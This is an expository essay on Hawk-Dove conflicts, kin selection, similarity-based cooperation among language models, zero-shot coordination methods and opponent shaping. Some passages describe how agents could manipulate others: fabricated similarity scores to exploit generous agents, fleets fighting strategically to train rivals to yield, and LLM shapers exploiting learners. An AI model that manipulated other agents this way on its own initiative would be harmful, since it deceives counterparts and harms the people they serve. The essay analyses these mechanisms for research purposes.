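Bergstrom distinguishes inclusive fitness, which counts the help an animal gives to its relatives, from personal fitness, which counts the help it receives from them.

The two measures give different predictions when each animal is born either a Hawk or a Dove. By inclusive fitness, the share of Hawks should settle at (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r), which is 22% when V = 2, C = 6 and r = 0.2. But at that share, Hawks average a payoff of only 0.49 per contest, because 38% of their contests are against other Hawks, while Doves average 0.82. Hawks therefore keep declining until they make up 8% of the population. The correct formula for their share is V/C − r/(1 − r), or zero where this is negative.

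If animals instead inherit a probability of playing Hawk, that probability does settle at (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r). Grafen wrote that inclusive fitness here "amazingly happens to give the correct answer".

| Assortment r | Share of Hawks when each animal is always Hawk or always Dove | Probability of Hawk when each animal randomises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 22% |
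| 0.5 | 0 | 11% |

The gap arises because two related Hawks always fight each other. Two relatives that each fight with probability 22% choose separately, so often one fights while the other yields. Software could fit either column. A provider might run some agents that always insist and others that always give way, or a single model that chooses at random in each contest.

Hines and Maynard Smith extended the result for randomising animals to all symmetric games between two relatives. Any equilibrium under inclusive fitness is also one under personal fitness, but the converse does not hold.

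Later work has largely supported Grafen's measure. Okasha and Martens compared the two measures in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra gain or loss when both sides cooperate. Animals evolved to act as if they were maximising Grafen's measure, but they acted as if maximising inclusive fitness only when there was no extra term. Hawk-Dove contests have such a term, because the harm from fighting arises only if both sides play Hawk. In *Evolutionary dynamics of n-player games played by relatives*, Ohtsuki (2014) describes a growing consensus that, in games with more players too, simple inclusive-fitness accounting is of limited use when effects do not just add up.

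Simply adding a clone's payoff to one's own can predict the wrong outcome. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, takes a game in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. With the clone's payoff added, a mixed pair is worth 8 to each side, compared with 6 for two cooperators and 4 for two defectors, which suggests that the population should end up as a mixture. But a clone of fixed type only meets its own type, so mixed pairs never occur. Cooperation takes over because cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2.

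### Three reasons for copies to hold back

The two ways of counting payoffs correspond to different reasons for restraint. An agent might yield because it cares about its opponent's result, or it might not care but yield because agents that yield have done better and spread. An agent that can reason might also yield because it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose.

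The table applies each reason to two exact copies with V = 6 and C = 2, where strangers would fight.

| Reason | Comparison that favours yielding | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | The two copies get 6 in total if the intruder yields, 4 if it fights | Each copy comes to value only its own result |
| Selection under assortment | A version that respects owners averages 3 against itself, one that always fights averages 2 | Versions start to meet at random |
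| Evidence of the other's choice | The same 3 and 2, if the agent judges its behaviour in both roles together | The agent concludes that the other's choice is independent of its own |

Philosophers disagree about whether the evidential reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent should count only what its choice brings about. Since it cannot change what a separate agent decides at the same moment, it should defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma even against a copy. Under evidential decision theory, it should also consider what its choice indicates. If copies decide alike, each can expect the other to match its choice, whether it cooperates or defects. Kundu and colleagues compare exact copies to a single agent that decides for each side in turn without remembering the other decision. An agent reasoning evidentially treats a change of mind as affecting both decisions, while one reasoning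 causally treats it as affecting only the current one.

Selection uses the same arithmetic as evidential reasoning. Skyrms shows that when strategies are not paired at random, a strategy's average success is its success against each opponent, weighted by the probability of meeting that opponent given the strategy, and summed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey calculated the value of an action in the same way. But selection doesn't require agents to believe that their own choices are evidence about what their opponents will do. If cooperators meet cooperators more often, cooperation can spread among agents that never reason about one another.

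When one copy is the owner, the result of evidential reasoning depends on what the intruder assumes about its copy. If it assumes that the copy will take the same action, playing Dove gives it 3, because the two share, and playing Hawk gives it 2. If it assumes instead that the copy follows the same rule, with one action for each role, its choice is evidence of how the copy would act as an intruder. But the copy it faces is the owner and will fight anyway, so the intruder should fight, which gives it 2, rather than yield, which gives it 0. It would respect the owner only if it judged the whole rule, including the contests in which it will be the owner.

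### How copied software differs from kin

Copies of a program don't necessarily share goals. Two identical shopping agents may work for customers who both want the last seat on a flight, and one customer gains nothing when the other's agent succeeds. Running the same model also doesn't give an agent a stake in the other copies' success, unless its designers have trained or instructed it to care about them.

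Copies also stop behaving alike once they have different information. If one agent knows that its job is urgent and the other knows that its own can wait, they may choose differently despite having identical weights. Each agent's choice is then weaker evidence of what the other will do. Partners from separate training runs have different weights as well.

Assortment among software agents depends on who decides which versions survive. A company might test two versions in separate data centres and keep the one with the higher average payoff. Each version then meets only itself, so r is close to 1 and constant fighting lowers a version's chance of being kept. But if customers in a shared market each pick the agent that gets them the most, a rare aggressive version meets mostly peaceful ones. In that case r is close to 0 and the aggressive version spreads, even though most of the agents it meets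 may run on nearly the same model.

Separate rewards can lead to fighting even when two agents share one network. Standard policy-gradient training adjusts the network to increase each agent's reward as if its opponent's behaviour were fixed. With V = 6 and C = 2, an intruder gains 2 by fighting an owner, so training makes the network more aggressive. This also makes other copies more likely to attack the agent when it is the owner, but the training step doesn't account for that effect. Designers could include it by rewarding each agent for the total payoff of both, or by comparing versions of the network by how well each does against copies of itself.

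### Cooperation that depends on similarity

Agents might also act directly on a measure of how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, analyses a game in which two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Each policy receives a possibly noisy measure of how different the two policies are, then chooses its action. Policies that cooperate only with sufficiently similar ones can form cooperative equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but policies that always cooperate, or that cooperate more with dissimilar opponents, cannot.

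This works without evidential reasoning. If a principal submits a more selfish policy, the measured difference increases and the other policy defects in response. Because the selfish change causes the loss of cooperation, even a principal that counts only the effects of its own choice has a reason not to make the change.

Kundu and colleagues tested how language models respond to such a number when they can't control it. They told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100%, and that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators got 2 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one agent defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, so the resulting percentages are rough.

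| Model | Response to rising similarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, reached between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Randomised at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

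When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defecting was better whatever the other agent did, so two agents that reasoned alike would both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 argued the same at 100% similarity. Other models calculated what they could expect to get if the other agent copied their choice with the stated probability.

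Another language model sorted the written reasoning by type. Maximising their own payoff was an important consideration for all the models. Arguments that both agents would reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. This pattern fits evidential reasoning best of the three reasons for restraint. The models had no shared goal, and nothing in the experiment selected among them.

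### A similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues used this reasoning to define a similarity equilibrium. Suppose both agents use strategy s and one considers switching to strategy t. It assumes that the other will also switch to t with probability b, and otherwise keep s. Strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no such switch would raise the agent's expected payoff. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player assumes that the other will keep its strategy. When b is 1, both agents use whichever shared strategy gives them the highest expected payoff.

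The payoff from switching has the same form as personal fitness, with b in place of r. Bergstrom had described personal fitness similarly, as a rule to act as if a relative would mimic one's actions with probability r.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defecting agent gets 1 and expects 2b if it switches to cooperation. Cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2. Six of the nine models roughly followed this pattern, though most switched completely only at a somewhat higher score. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma already cooperated almost fully at scores of 10% to 30%.

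The researchers also tested five of the models on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or give way. If both go straight they lose 10 each. One that goes straight while the other gives way gets 1 and the other loses 1, and if both give way they get 0. This is the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 20, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. In the similarity equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability

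(1 − b)/(10(1 + b))

which is (V/C)(1 − b)/(1 + b), the same formula as for relatives that randomise. The probability is 10% at b = 0, about 3% at b = 0.5 and zero at b = 1.

Similarity could change behavior much less here, because most models already gave way about 90% of the time when the prompt did not mention similarity. With almost any similarity score, they gave way more often, usually every time, so they became cautious sooner than the formula predicts. The clearest effects appeared at low scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way only 70% to 90% of the time when similarity was below 80%. At 0%, Gemini's rate dropped to 70% and Gemma's to zero.

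These drops came from the idea that a completely different driver would not make the same choice, so going straight was safe. But in the formula, b = 0 means that the other driver's choice is independent, not opposite. On these figures, two copies of Gemma that were told they had nothing in common would crash every time.

None of these games had an owner. If the drivers in Chicken could see which of them was the owner and both followed either possession convention, one would get 1 and the other −1, so they would average 0 without having to be similar. Exact copies get the same average by always giving way.

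### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score is a good reason for restraint only if it reflects how the other agent will decide. Kundu and colleagues therefore told models where the score supposedly came from, such as questions on moral dilemmas, academic knowledge or personality. The source made little difference. In two control conditions, the score came from comparing die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to each agent. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as this meaningless number rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

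Changing the wording could also undo the effect. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

Agents could try to judge similarity for themselves, but the models tended to see a resemblance even where their behaviour differed. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, their answers seldom agreed, so they defected almost every time when agreement was used as the similarity score. Their average payoff was 1.02, on a scale where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and their average payoff was 1.62.

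The higher earnings depended on both sides being generous. An agent that responds generously to any high score is easy to exploit, and Kundu and colleagues warn that others could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores. In a contest over a processor, for example, an intruder that always fights could claim to be a copy of the holder. If the holder believed this claim, it might offer to share the processor and end up losing it.

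## Do separately trained agents share a convention?

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention because each adjusts to the others. Agents from different developers may not meet until they have finished learning. If one has learned to respect owners and the other has learned that owners give way, they may fight each other even though each avoids fights with its training partners.

Researchers call the problem of working with partners an agent hasn't trained with zero-shot coordination. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a version in which developers may agree on a learning method beforehand, but each then applies it alone, without sharing random seeds or communicating during training. To test coordination, researchers compare how agents perform with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with partners from a separate training run (cross-play).

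With V = 2 and C = 6, as in the first section, two agents earn an average of 1 each if they share a possession convention and −0.5 each if they follow opposite ones. If half of all training runs end at each convention, as the earlier models predict when nothing favours either role, agents from two random runs average 0.25, compared with 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium. If a share m of runs end at owner-respect, the average in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, is 1 − 3m(1 − m). This exceeds 2/3 only if one convention accounts for more than about 87% of runs. A developer who tests agents only in self-play will not notice the problem, because agents in every population average 1 with their own members.

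### Levers and coloured cards

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced the problem with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward of 1 if they pull the same one. The levers have no labels, so the players can only guess, and they average 0.1. If the reward for one lever is 0.9 instead, guessing among the other nine averages only about 0.11. The players do far better choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Agents trained in self-play learned to pull one of the levers with a reward of 1. They got the full reward with their training partners but failed with agents from other training runs.

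Other-Play changes the training partner. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, the ways to relabel it without changing its rules or rewards. In each training episode, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling. If an agent always pulls "lever 3", its partner's lever 3 is usually a different lever, so this habit earns little reward. The 0.9 lever gives a reward of 0.9 under every relabelling, and agents learn to choose it.

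A harder test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, all built on a reinforcement learner called SAD. Swapping the cards' colours doesn't affect the game, so Other-Play shuffled the colours separately for each player. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable.

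| Method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, plain SAD agents misread each other's signals. One agent hinted at a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took it as a request to play the second. People had similar trouble with self-play agents. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 with a self-play agent and 15.75 with an Other-Play agent.

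### When several solutions are equally good

Relabelling does not always leave a single best policy. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) analysed a game with two levers and two rounds, in which players gain 1 point for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different ones. They can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Other-Play rates these policies equally, and some training runs produced one policy and some the other. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain why Other-Play alone left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi.

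They fixed the problem by ranking the tied policies with an arbitrary function that every developer uses. This worked in their experiments, but they consider it unsatisfactory because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary agreements.

Another of their games is closer to possession. One of the two players has an extra task in the last round, so the players can be told apart. If they fail to match in the first round, the best policies under Other-Play make one particular player switch levers. But the extra task has nothing to do with who should switch, so the choice of player still seems arbitrary.

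### Progress since 2025

Other-Play is no longer the best method in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used PPO, the standard policy-gradient method, with a larger bonus for keeping actions random during training. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. When they raised the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05, the average two-player cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score hardly changed.

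Another advantage over Other-Play is that developers need not know the game's symmetries in advance. Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised learner reaches the same policy from every starting point, though that policy may be a poor one. In Yokai, another cooperative game, cross-play scores matched self-play scores only when the bonus was so large that agents could no longer learn effectively.

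Even developers who agree on a method will write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated this by building 22 versions of Other-Play with different networks and training settings. They kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. In the game Yokai, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The differences in code therefore did not measurably worsen cross-play, though the researchers tested only one game and one basic learning algorithm.

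Companies that sell language models have not necessarily agreed on any method. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Since the light could stand for either animal, strangers do best to remove the wall, which guarantees them 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 guessed "dog". Each justified its reading as the usual or natural one.

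Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% of cases to about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, relying on a convention that it did not share even with a copy of itself.

### Is possession a cue that strangers can share?

If "owner" and "intruder" are interchangeable labels, swapping them changes no payoffs. Other-Play treats this swap as a symmetry, so an agent's partner reads the labels the other way round in half of the training episodes. Under these conditions, owner-respect and its reverse both earn an average of 0.25. Other-Play therefore gives no basis for choosing either convention, and it trains agents to ignore possession.

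Suppose the owner has an unrelated duty, such as writing a log entry after each contest. Exchanging the labels is no longer a symmetry, because the roles now differ in more than name. But if the duty affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning, both conventions are still equally good. Other-Play allows either one, so separate runs may again result in different conventions.

Possession can lead separately trained agents to the same convention if it makes one convention work better than the other. Suppose the agents share a reward, the resource is worth 2 but goes unused if both step back, and moving it to a new holder wastes 0.1. Owner-respect then earns each agent 1, and the reverse earns 0.95. Developers could all work out that owner-respect is best without talking to each other. Owner-respect could also be best if the holder is already at the resource and the newcomer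 has to travel, or if only the holder knows how to finish the job. When the holder has no further use for the resource, the same reasoning favours the newcomer.

A small advantage may still not lead separate runs to the same convention. As shown earlier, a population can end at the reverse convention despite a premium for owners if its intruders start out more aggressive. A large bonus for randomness doesn't necessarily help. If it makes each agent fight about half the time during training, the pair earns −1 on average when the owner plays Hawk and 0.95 when the owner plays Dove. The intruder faces nearly the same choice, so both come to favour Dove. After training, they both step back and leave the resource unused.

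Other cues may also compete with possession. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, players could coordinate on a lever with a slightly higher reward (1.01) or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Two agents could similarly disagree over a processor if one defers to whoever is using it and the other gives priority to a job marked "urgent".

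A cue is most useful to strangers if both can observe it directly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds such a cue to Other-Play by letting each agent observe what its partner is attending to and training it to act on that information. A visible lock or running process could be a similar cue when agents compete for resources. But agents trained separately could still attach opposite meanings to the cue, unless something about the situation favours one meaning.

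### When the agents have separate rewards

These methods assume that an agent and all its future partners receive the same reward. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) relaxes this assumption for partners that have the same final objective but get different rewards along the way. Owners and intruders have a deeper conflict, because each wants the prize for itself.

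The table shows what training against relabelled partners would lead to when possession is only a label, with V = 2 and C = 6. The numbers are each agent's average payoff. With a "shared reward", both agents try to maximise their combined payoff.

| | Shared reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two Doves divide the prize | Never play Hawk: 1 | Play Hawk a third of the time: 0.67 |
| Two Doves leave the prize unused | Play Hawk a quarter of the time: 0.25 | Play Hawk half the time: 0 |

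Agents with a common possession convention would get 1 in all four cases. Agents with a shared reward don't need the convention if they can divide the prize, because both can safely play Dove. This doesn't work with separate rewards, because an agent whose partner always plays Dove gets 2 by playing Hawk and only 1 by sharing.

Real agents can behave like two Doves that leave a prize unused. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. This caution works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars that share it block each other.

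Separate rewards also weaken the case for using Other-Play. Hu and colleagues argue that if one developer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too, but their proof assumes a common reward. A developer that cares only about its own agents may prefer a method that makes them more aggressive.

Developers may also disagree about which convention to adopt. Suppose a new company's agents are intruders in 70% of their contests. They would average 0.6 under owner-respect and 1.4 under the reverse convention, while an established company whose agents are owners in 70% of contests would average 1.4 and 0.6. Still, the new company would do worst if it followed the reverse convention alone, because its agents would average −1.1 against owner-respecters.

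### Ways to bring strangers together

One remedy is to train with varied partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a population-based approach, in which a developer creates a diverse pool of simulated partners and then trains an agent to respond as well as possible to them. If half of the pool follows each possession convention, the agent's best response is to play Dove in both roles. It then averages 0.5, twice the cross-play average of 0.25, but its partners average 1.5 at its expense. If more than two-thirds of the pool respects owners, the agent learns to respect them too. Developers who use different pools may therefore still produce agents that clash.

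The evidence that training with varied partners helps agents coordinate with new ones is mixed. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents for Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that greater partner diversity often fails to make agents reliable with new partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), agents instead trained with a single partner on a vast range of tasks, and they worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods. Varied tasks might discourage conventions that depend on one layout, but they would not necessarily favor respect for possession, because "take what another agent is holding" applies to new resources as easily as "leave it alone" does.

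Building a pool can also take a lot of computing. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 40 hours on one graphics processor for each two-player Hanabi run. At that rate, a pool of 20 partners would take over 800 hours on the same processor before the main training began.

Publishing a protocol takes much less work. It could state that the current holder keeps the resource. Two agents that follow it earn 1 each, and a follower that meets an agent at the mixed equilibrium still earns 2/3, so early adopters lose nothing in a population that ignores possession. Most of that work is reaching an agreement. Developers have to settle what counts as holding a resource, and those whose agents are usually intruders have to accept a rule that favours others.

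A protocol that gives only general advice can make agents too cautious. Hayler and colleagues gave models a short definition of good coordination, under which they should avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments that could be flipped. In the cat-and-dog game, it raised the average score for two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast from −0.75 to 5, the score for playing safe. But in a similar game with ten rounds, where players had time to develop a signal, the score fell from 96 to 50 because they chose the safe option every time. Under the same definition, agents would have to reject the convention of respecting owners whenever the reverse would work equally well, so a protocol for possession has to specify which convention to follow.

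Strangers that expect to meet again can instead adapt to each other. The two conventions require opposite actions in each role, so an agent can tell from a single contest which one its partner follows, if the partner always follows one of them. On average, an agent that plays Dove in the first contest earns 0.5 from it and can earn 1 from each later contest.

If both agents are adapting, they could each play Hawk a third of the time until one fights and the other yields, and then treat the result as a precedent. This takes 2.25 contests on average, and each agent's total payoff is about 0.75 lower than if they had shared a convention from the start. They would take this loss again with every new partner, and the precedent would be useless if they never met that partner again.

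They also have to interpret the precedent the same way, a problem Treutlein and colleagues found in the two-round game. Suppose agent A holds a file and agent B yields. A may conclude that owners keep what they have, while B concludes that the two will take turns. If A is holding the file again when they next meet, both will fight for it.

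## Can forward-looking agents exploit a convention?

If each contest is considered separately, owner-respect is stable because an intruder loses by fighting an owner that fights back. But an intruder that expects many contests with the same owner may accept losses in the early ones if fighting teaches the owner to yield later.

### Teaching an owner to yield

Suppose the same two agents meet repeatedly, one always as owner and the other always as intruder, with V = 2 and C = 6. The owner is a myopic learner, and the intruder fights every time. For the first n contests, the owner fights back and the intruder loses an average of 2 per contest. After that, the owner yields and the intruder gains 2 each time. The intruder would have earned 0 in every contest by respecting the owner.

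If d is the discount factor from one contest to the next, the losses add up to 2(1 − d^n)/(1 − d) and the gains to 2d^n/(1 − d). Teaching therefore pays if

d^n > 1/2

For n = 10, the discount factor d must exceed about 0.93. Without discounting, the intruder needs more than 20 contests in total. For other values of V and C, d^n must exceed (C − V)/(C + V), so the intruder must be more patient when fights are more harmful. With C = 18 and n = 10, the threshold for d rises to 0.98.

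The number of fights depends on how fast the owner learns. Suppose the owner is a simple payoff learner whose estimates start at 2 for Hawk and 1 for Dove, and each fight counts at its average payoff of −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the owner first yields after three fights, and with a rate of 0.01 it takes 29. A rate of 0.03 gives the ten fights of the example, but yielding to a Hawk earns the owner nothing, so its estimate for Dove falls too and it sometimes fights again. It fights 13 more times over the next 114 contests before it yields for good. These extra fights raise the required discount factor from 0.93 to about 0.95.

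If the two agents took turns as owner, the teacher would fight in both roles and the learner would come to yield in both. The teacher would win every contest, like the dominant agent in a fixed ranking, so the result is not the reverse convention.

### Reputation and strategic teaching

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study when a player benefits from being stubborn. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but has seen all earlier play. The Stackelberg action is the one to which the long-lived player would most like to commit itself. If opponents assign any positive probability to the player being a type that always plays this action, a patient enough player can expect nearly the payoff it would get by committing.

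In the Hawk-Dove game the Stackelberg action is Hawk, since the best reply to it is Dove. Suppose a long-lived intruder meets a new owner each time, and the first owner thinks there is a 1% chance that this intruder always fights. An owner will fight only if it expects Hawk with a probability of at most V/C, or one third. If the intruder plays Hawk against an owner who fights, Bayes' rule at least triples the probability that it always fights. So if the intruder keeps playing Hawk, at most four owners will fight it, because four triplings raise the probability from 1% to 81%, and the next owner yields. Even if the first owner put the chance at one in a million, at most 12 owners would fight.

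The theorem requires a patient player, a record that every opponent can see, and opponents that draw conclusions from it. The game also has to last long enough for opponents to learn. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that it may not when a player's actions can end the game early. If each fight carried a 10% risk that an operator would shut the intruder down for good, only 35% of intruders would get through ten fights.

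A simple payoff learner forms no beliefs about stubborn types, but an opponent can still teach it. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considers learning rules that use a player's own payoffs and the actions it observes, but not the opponent's payoffs. When both players follow such rules, they must reach a Nash equilibrium in every game that has one without randomisation. A teacher can exploit such a rule by behaving as if its own payoffs were different. For example, an intruder could act as if the prize were worth 10 to it. Fighting would then be its best action whatever the owner did, and in the only equilibrium the intruder would fight and the owner would yield. Because the owner's rule doesn't use the intruder's payoffs, it works just as it would if the prize really were worth 10 to the intruder, and leads the owner to yield.

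Averaged over all such games, the teacher gets at least what it could get by committing itself first. Schipper concludes that players have no lasting incentive to keep these learning rules, except in games where a player's own payoffs already reveal what to do. The teacher can start without knowing the owner's payoffs and infer them from the owner's behaviour, if the owner's rule looks back over a limited number of rounds and the teacher has a longer memory. The proof assumes that the same two players keep meeting, that each sees what the other did, and that the teacher cares about the long run. For a teacher that discounts the future, whether teaching is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, and the proof gives no limit on that.

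### Why teaching fails in a crowd

In a large population with random, anonymous meetings, a teacher bears the loss from a fight, but others get most of the benefit. Suppose there are 1,000 owners and 1,000 intruders, and a single fight is enough to make an owner yield forever. The teacher loses 2 in the fight and meets that owner again only once in 1,000 contests on average, while every other intruder that meets the owner gets 1 instead of 0 without having fought. Even if the teacher could recognise that owner, the lesson would be worthwhile only with a discount factor above 0.999, compared with 0.5 if the two met every time.

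If an owner needed ten fights to learn the lesson, the teaching would probably fail. The teacher would need about 10,000 contests to fight the same owner ten times. In between, the owner would meet thousands of intruders that yield, and each of those contests would teach it again that fighting pays.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, conclude that myopic play is close to optimal in a large enough population of this kind. They add that the same holds if everyone sees the population's average behaviour, because one player hardly affects the average. A very patient player can still be an exception.

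Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, models a possible exception. One rational player is among many that use fictitious play, meaning that each chooses the best reply to its own past opponents' average behavior. What one player learns can then spread to others by contagion. An owner that has learned to yield may embolden the next intruder it meets, which then fights other owners. The rational player therefore sometimes gains by looking beyond the current contest.

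In games with two players and two actions, however, Ellison finds that contagion favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer choice against a partner equally likely to follow either. When the prize is worth the same to owners and intruders, neither possession convention is safer. If it is worth slightly more to owners, respecting owners is safer, so contagion would probably work against an aggressive intruder.

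### A few identifiable systems

Many AI agents would compete against rivals they can recognize rather than in an anonymous crowd. A handful of companies might run most of the agents that compete for some resource, and accounts and keys would show who runs each agent. An agent trying to teach others would then meet the same learners again and could keep a record of each.

Suppose an intruder meets k owners in rotation and has to fight each of them ten times to teach them, and no other intruder undoes what they learn. The intruder gains from teaching them if d^(10k) exceeds 1/2.

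| Number of owners | Fights needed | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.9993 |

Software agents can meet these limits more easily than it might seem, because their contests can follow one another quickly. At one contest a minute, an intruder would finish teaching ten owners in 100 minutes and, if it didn't discount future payoffs, would recover its losses in another 100.

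A shared record makes teaching even easier. In Levine and Fudenberg's model, the long-lived player can teach opponents it has never met because they know its history. A platform that published each agent's past behaviour would help other agents avoid aggressive ones, but it would also give aggressive agents a reason to build a reputation.

A company could also teach owners to yield by having its whole fleet fight as intruders. If owners cannot tell whose agent they face, they learn to yield once more than a third of all intruders fight. But the fleet's own agents would then do worse as owners if other intruders learned to fight too. A company whose agents are owners half the time averages 1 under either convention, so it would gain nothing. The new company in the previous section, whose agents were intruders in 70% of their contests, would go from 0.6 to 1.4. While teaching, its agents would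 average −0.8, assuming that other intruders still yielded to them. Without discounting, the campaign would leave the company better off only if it took up less than about 36% of the company's contests. Owners that can identify the company's agents may instead learn to yield to them alone, in which case those agents would gain as intruders and lose nothing as owners.

### Learners that anticipate learning

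In the calculations so far, the teacher follows a fixed plan. Opponent shaping is a family of methods by which a learner discovers such plans in training. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Foerster and colleagues, introduced the first, known as LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its behaviour to raise its payoff against the opponent's current behaviour. A LOLA learner instead considers its payoff after the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on the learner's own behaviour, so LOLA differentiates through it, calculating how a small change in the learner's behaviour would change what the opponent learns.

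In the Hawk-Dove example, let x and y again be the probabilities that the owner and the intruder fight, and let both learners adjust these probabilities directly. The owner's next step changes x by η(1 − 3y), where η is its step size. To first order, a LOLA intruder follows the slope

(1 − 3x) + 3η(1 + 3y)

The first part is the ordinary gain from fighting. The second is the gain from making the owner less aggressive, which is always positive. At the mixed equilibrium, where x and y are 1/3, the first part is zero, so the second pushes the intruder towards Hawk. When respect for owners is already settled, with x = 1 and y = 0, the slope is −2 + 3η. This is negative unless η exceeds 2/3, so the intruder keeps yielding at ordinary step sizes. LOLA accounts for the effect of only one learning step, and a settled owner takes many steps to give in. A LOLA intruder can therefore win an undecided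 contest but is unlikely to overturn an established convention.

Model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, trains the shaper to look further ahead. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and maximises the shaper's total payoff over that game. SHAPER, a later version, uses a single network that keeps its memory while the opponent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to language models. The shaper read the last round's actions and a running count of past outcomes. Its opponent updated after every 20 rounds, but the shaper updated only after 100, so it saw the effects of several of the opponent's updates first.

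Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, which the researchers trained further by reinforcement learning. When two ordinary learners played Chicken, one always ended up going straight and the other swerving, but which one went straight varied from run to run. Each player averaged 2.00 over ten runs. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. The result was nearly the same when the learner began with a strong tendency to go straight. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce this advantage.

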